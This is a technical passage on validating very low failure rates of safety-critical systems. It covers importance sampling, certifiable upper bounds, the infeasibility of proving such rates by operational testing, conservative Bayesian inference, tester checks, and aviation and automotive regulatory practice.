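Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. They consider a standard Gaussian variable that fails above γ or below −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, and a proposal centred on γ. As γ grows, the true relative variance grows exponentially, but the relative variance measured from any realistic number of runs almost certainly stays small. The estimate settles on the probability of failure above γ alone, which is the less likely of the two failures when k is below 1.

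Missing a failure mode does less harm if the mode contributes little to the total risk. If the ceiling were 16 metres up instead of 13, climbs would contribute only 4% of the drone's risk. In *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue that variance is therefore too strict a standard for judging estimators. They ask instead whether a moderate number of runs gives an estimate close to p with high probability. Under standard large-deviation assumptions, they prove that a proposal centred on the most likely failure meets this criterion as failures become rarer, if no other failure is equally likely.

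Their experiments include a ten-step random walk that fails if its running total ever passes a limit, so it closely resembles the drone example. At p = 3.2 × 10^-11, they drew 10,000 runs per estimate and repeated the experiment 100,000 times. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 90% of the time with a proposal centred on the most likely failure, and 91% of the time with one that covered all ten locally most likely failures. Leaving out the other nine therefore made almost no difference. A more cautious interval, 1.7 times as wide, contained the true value 99% of the time.

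This is reassuring only if the search has found the dominant mode. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a missing mode matters for a given system and number of runs, and they call for diagnostic methods. More runs don't solve the problem, because Bai and colleagues' criterion holds only while the sample is too small to hit the missing modes. Systems with neural networks can also have very many modes. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, a week-long search found 100 locally most likely failures but not all of them.

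Mixing in ordinary runs, as Dietrich and colleagues do, is too slow as a safeguard here. If ordinary runs make up 5% of the sample, ruling out a missed mode of probability 10^-11 with 95% confidence takes about 6 × 10^12 runs in total, 20 times as many as naive Monte Carlo. A guarantee that needs fewer runs has to rest on some assumption about how the system behaves.

### A guaranteed upper bound

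Arief and colleagues assume that making a disturbance more extreme never turns a failure into a safe run. They call this orthogonal monotonicity. The original drone satisfies it, because a larger drop at any step can only lower the final altitude.

Under this assumption, one safe run proves that many others are safe. If the drone survives drops of 2.9 metres at all five steps, it also survives every flight with a smaller drop at each step. The method uses this to estimate a probability that can't be smaller than p:

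1. Run any search method and label each run as safe or failing.
2. For each safe run, mark as safe every sequence in which no disturbance is more extreme. Treat everything else as a possible failure.
3. Train a neural network to separate the failing runs from the safe ones, then tighten its threshold until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the region from step 2. This replaces a jagged boundary with a simpler one.
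4. Find every locally most likely point in the network's failure region by mathematical optimisation. This is possible because the network's formula is known, even though the system is a black box.
5. Use importance sampling with a proposal centred on all those points to estimate the probability of the region.

The region contains every real failure, so the region's probability is at least p. The estimate in step 5 has some sampling error, but it can't miss a mode, because step 4 finds them all. Step 5 needs no further simulator runs, since the network is used to classify sequences as failures.

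The first of four experiments used a two-variable formula with probabilities as low as about 10^-24. The cross-entropy method with a single Gaussian gave estimates about 50% too low, although its estimated relative error was mostly below 5%. Multilevel splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. The new method's upper bounds held, even though its search runs came from the same flawed cross-entropy proposal.

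In the second experiment, failure meant leaving a five-dimensional ball, so there were infinitely many equally likely failures. At p = 1.2 × 10^-8, the cross-entropy method underestimated p even with a mixture of 50 Gaussians, while the upper bounds again held. The third experiment used a ten-step random walk, and the bound was at most 2.5 times the true value after 30,000 samples. Failure was not very rare in this case. Naive Monte Carlo had a relative error of 15% after a million runs, which implies that p was near 4 × 10^-5.

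In the last experiment, a simulated car followed another whose throttle changed randomly 15 times. Arief and colleagues calculate that 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds would be enough to assess whether the crash rate was below 10^-8, compared with 3.7 months for naive Monte Carlo. They had no reference value for this experiment. Their evidence for monotonicity was a set of plots in which they varied five of the 15 throttle changes, two at a time.

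The bound gets looser as the number of disturbances grows. For the drone, the flight with five drops of 2.9 metres comes within half a metre of failure, yet about one ordinary flight in 110 lies outside the region that flight proves safe. Lowering the bound to near 10^-11 takes many safe runs with different combinations of drops, and a system with hundreds of steps would need far more. *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation Using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (Arief, 2025) lists this looseness as a limitation and describes the method as suitable when an upper bound is enough, but not when the tester needs an accurate estimate.

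Monotonicity is also least safe to assume for a system with a controller. The multirotor with the sign error violates monotonicity because a stronger push along one axis can move the vehicle out of its diagonal corridor and let the controller recover it. Similarly, an aircraft that climbs faster may trigger an earlier avoidance advisory. For such systems, the guarantee would be invalid and the bound could be too low.

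When a program's code is available, analysis can remove some of the uncertainty. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines sampling with symbolic reasoning, which works out exactly which inputs follow a given path through a program. Its intervals contain the true failure rate with a chosen confidence no matter when the tester stops, a guarantee that the intervals in the test-track experiments with a real car lack.

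### Confirming the number in operation

Testing a system in real operation avoids the errors of a simulated environment, but it is a form of naive Monte Carlo, so it takes too long to confirm a very low failure rate. Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10^9 hours takes 3 × 10^9 hours of operation without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one copy, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running at once.

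Butler and Finelli also rejected a popular shortcut, having separate teams write versions of a program and combining the versions' outputs by vote. If two versions each fail independently on one input in 100,000, they fail together on one in 10 billion. But if 1% of one version's failures coincide with the other's, they fail together on one in 10 million. Testing can't establish independence to the required precision without observing those joint failures, and experiments had found that separately written programs do fail on the same inputs. Assuming that the versions fail independently resembles a tester's error of assuming that successive gusts are independent.

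In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If every failure rate is equally plausible beforehand and the system has run for t_0 hours without failing, then

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t_0 / (t_0 + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000. To claim a 50% chance of surviving 10^9 hours, someone must either observe 10^9 hours without a failure or already have strong reasons to believe the system is that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that evidence about design and development could provide so much confidence.

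Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the calculation to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the RAND Corporation. US drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality. That would take 100 test cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring a rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

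A commercial fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover 275 million miles in under two years, but the public would already be riding in them or sharing the road with them. The same fleet would take 200 years to confirm a target of 10^-10 fatalities per mile, which Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, consider likely for self-driving cars.

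Zhao and colleagues answer the pessimists with conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a complete prior distribution over the failure rate, and when the data contain few or no failures, the prior's shape can determine the result. The conservative method requires only two statements: the engineer has confidence θ that the rate is at or below a goal ε, and the rate can't be below some physical floor, such as the rate of catastrophic tyre failures. It then considers every prior consistent with these statements and reports the lowest resulting confidence.

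For failure-free operation, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above the rate p that the engineer wants to rule out. The number of clean miles (or flights) needed for confidence c is then approximately

n = [ln(c/(1 − c)) − ln(θ/(1 − θ))] / (p − ε)

If the goal is 100 times better than the claim, 95% confidence requires:

| Prior confidence that the system meets the goal | Clean miles to show fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million | Clean flights to show p below 10^-11 |
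|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 520 billion |
| 50% | 273 million | 300 billion |
| 80% | 144 million | 160 billion |
| 90% | 69 million | 75 billion |
| 94% | 18 million | 20 billion |

At 95% prior confidence, no testing is necessary because the engineer already believes the claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that the method can make testing feasible if confidence is already fairly high. This qualifies the 1993 argument but does not overturn it. Good prior evidence can cut the mileage needed for the road target by a factor of four or more, but the number of flights needed for 10^-11 remains infeasible unless nearly all the confidence comes from the prior.

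Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, later proved free of safety faults. They also count failure-free simulation as evidence, so a simulated estimate could raise θ, but it should do so only as far as the engineer trusts the nominal model and the search for failure modes.

A single fatality can undo the benefit. With 90% prior confidence and a floor of 10^-15 per mile, their theorem then requires about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million, because the worst-case prior now places that 90% probability at the floor, where even one fatality would be almost impossible. Software updates are a separate problem because they can change the failure rate. Zhao and colleagues extend the method to carry evidence from one version to the next, but this requires some prior knowledge of how the two versions' failure rates are related.

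Operational records can also be misleading. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can brake unnecessarily or fail to brake when it should. If the log records that the monitor erred but not which error it made, even a deliberately cautious analysis can be dangerously optimistic. Deciding whether the monitor was right to brake often requires simulating what would have happened had it not braked, so operational data don't always provide a check independent of simulation.

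Bishop and colleagues propose an approach that requires less at the start. A company deploys a few vehicles for a limited period, and each safe period supports a somewhat larger deployment. This limits harm while evidence accumulates, but it does not establish a rate near 10^-11 in advance.

### Checks a tester can make

Since nobody can observe such a failure rate directly, a tester has to check the method that produced the estimate. The simplest check is to run the method on a problem with a known answer. On the drone problem, the Markov chain method overestimated p by about 50% on average, which no single run would have revealed. The test problem should share the features that make the real one hard, because a method that succeeds on the drone may still fail on a system with two failure modes or a controller.

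Another check is to enlarge the disturbances until naive Monte Carlo works. At σ = 2, the drone fails in about 4 of every 10,000 flights, and at σ = 1.8 in about 1 of every 10,000. The tester can compare the method's estimates with naive Monte Carlo at those settings, then reduce σ in steps and see whether the estimates change smoothly.

Counting failures at larger σ can also give a rough estimate at the original setting, σ = 1. Large deviation theory predicts that ln p falls almost in a straight line as 1/σ² grows. A line through the values at σ = 2 and σ = 1.8 gives p = 5.7 × 10^-12 at σ = 1, about 40% too low. With 100 million runs at each setting, sampling would add an error of about 15%. That is 200 million runs in total, compared with the 10^13 that naive Monte Carlo needs for a 10% error. Romani de Oliveira and Musiak mention a similar extrapolation method in structural engineering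 and warn that a failure region with a complicated shape can cause difficulties.

The extrapolation assumes that the same kind of failure dominates at every disturbance size. When disturbances are large, the dominant failures tend to be those that can happen in many ways. As disturbances shrink, the most likely path to failure comes to dominate, even if few variations of it also lead to failure. Equipment faults may not depend on disturbance size at all. In Blom and colleagues' study of self-separating aircraft, nearly all the collision risk came from communication faults. A tester who enlarged only the gusts could overlook these faults.

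Repeating the whole procedure with new random numbers shows whether the stated error bar is realistic. It can't reveal an error that every repetition shares, as happened with the pendulum proposals that consistently found only one direction of fall. Each repetition should therefore include a new search, preferably from a different starting point. A tester can also plant a known rare bug in the system and check whether the search finds it.

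Agreement between different methods is stronger evidence if the methods have different weaknesses. Importance sampling can miss a mode that its proposal doesn't cover, and splitting can miss sudden faults. But both can miss the same mode. In the car-following experiment, the cross-entropy method and splitting both gave stable estimates that Arief and colleagues believe were too low.

When methods disagree, the choice between them depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Parulekar and Liu point out that underestimates can miss real failure modes, while overestimates can cause false alarms and waste auditing effort. For release decisions, it makes sense to treat underestimates as the worse error.

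### What authorities accept from simulation

Aviation authorities accept simulation for specific claims that flight tests can support. Automatic landing closely resembles the NASA landing problem. European certification specifications allow an average probability of at most one in a million that a main wheel touches down more than 21 metres from the runway centreline. Manufacturers demonstrate this with large numbers of simulated landings, backed by flight tests that check the simulator. A separate limit of one in 100,000 applies when one variable, such as the wind, is held at its worst permitted value. This addresses the risk that the assumed distribution of that variable is wrong.

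Authorities treat software differently. The FAA relies on disciplined development under DO-178C, an industry standard that its European counterpart also recognises. The standard provides no way to claim a software failure rate, because the committee that wrote it did not trust the available prediction methods. A simulated probability of 10^-11 would therefore not replace that process. For ACAS X, simulation helped to compare the new system with the old one and to find faults. Both uses depend less on the absolute number being accurate.

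For fully automated vehicles, the European Union's approval rules (Implementing Regulation 2022/1426) suggest a criterion of 10^-7 fatalities per hour of operation, or about 3 × 10^-10 per ten-second run if the risk is spread evenly. Manufacturers may use simulation as evidence if they show that it is credible for the purpose, including by comparing it with physical tests. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping has a similar requirement. The United States does not require approval before sale. Instead, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards.

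Salako and Muhammad describe the industry standards that support such assessments. ISO 26262 deals with faults in electronics and software. It sets a numerical target of 10^-8 per hour for the most critical functions, but this target covers random hardware failures, not software mistakes. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the sensors or algorithms aren't good enough. UL 4600 deals with how to scrutinise the evidence for an autonomous system.
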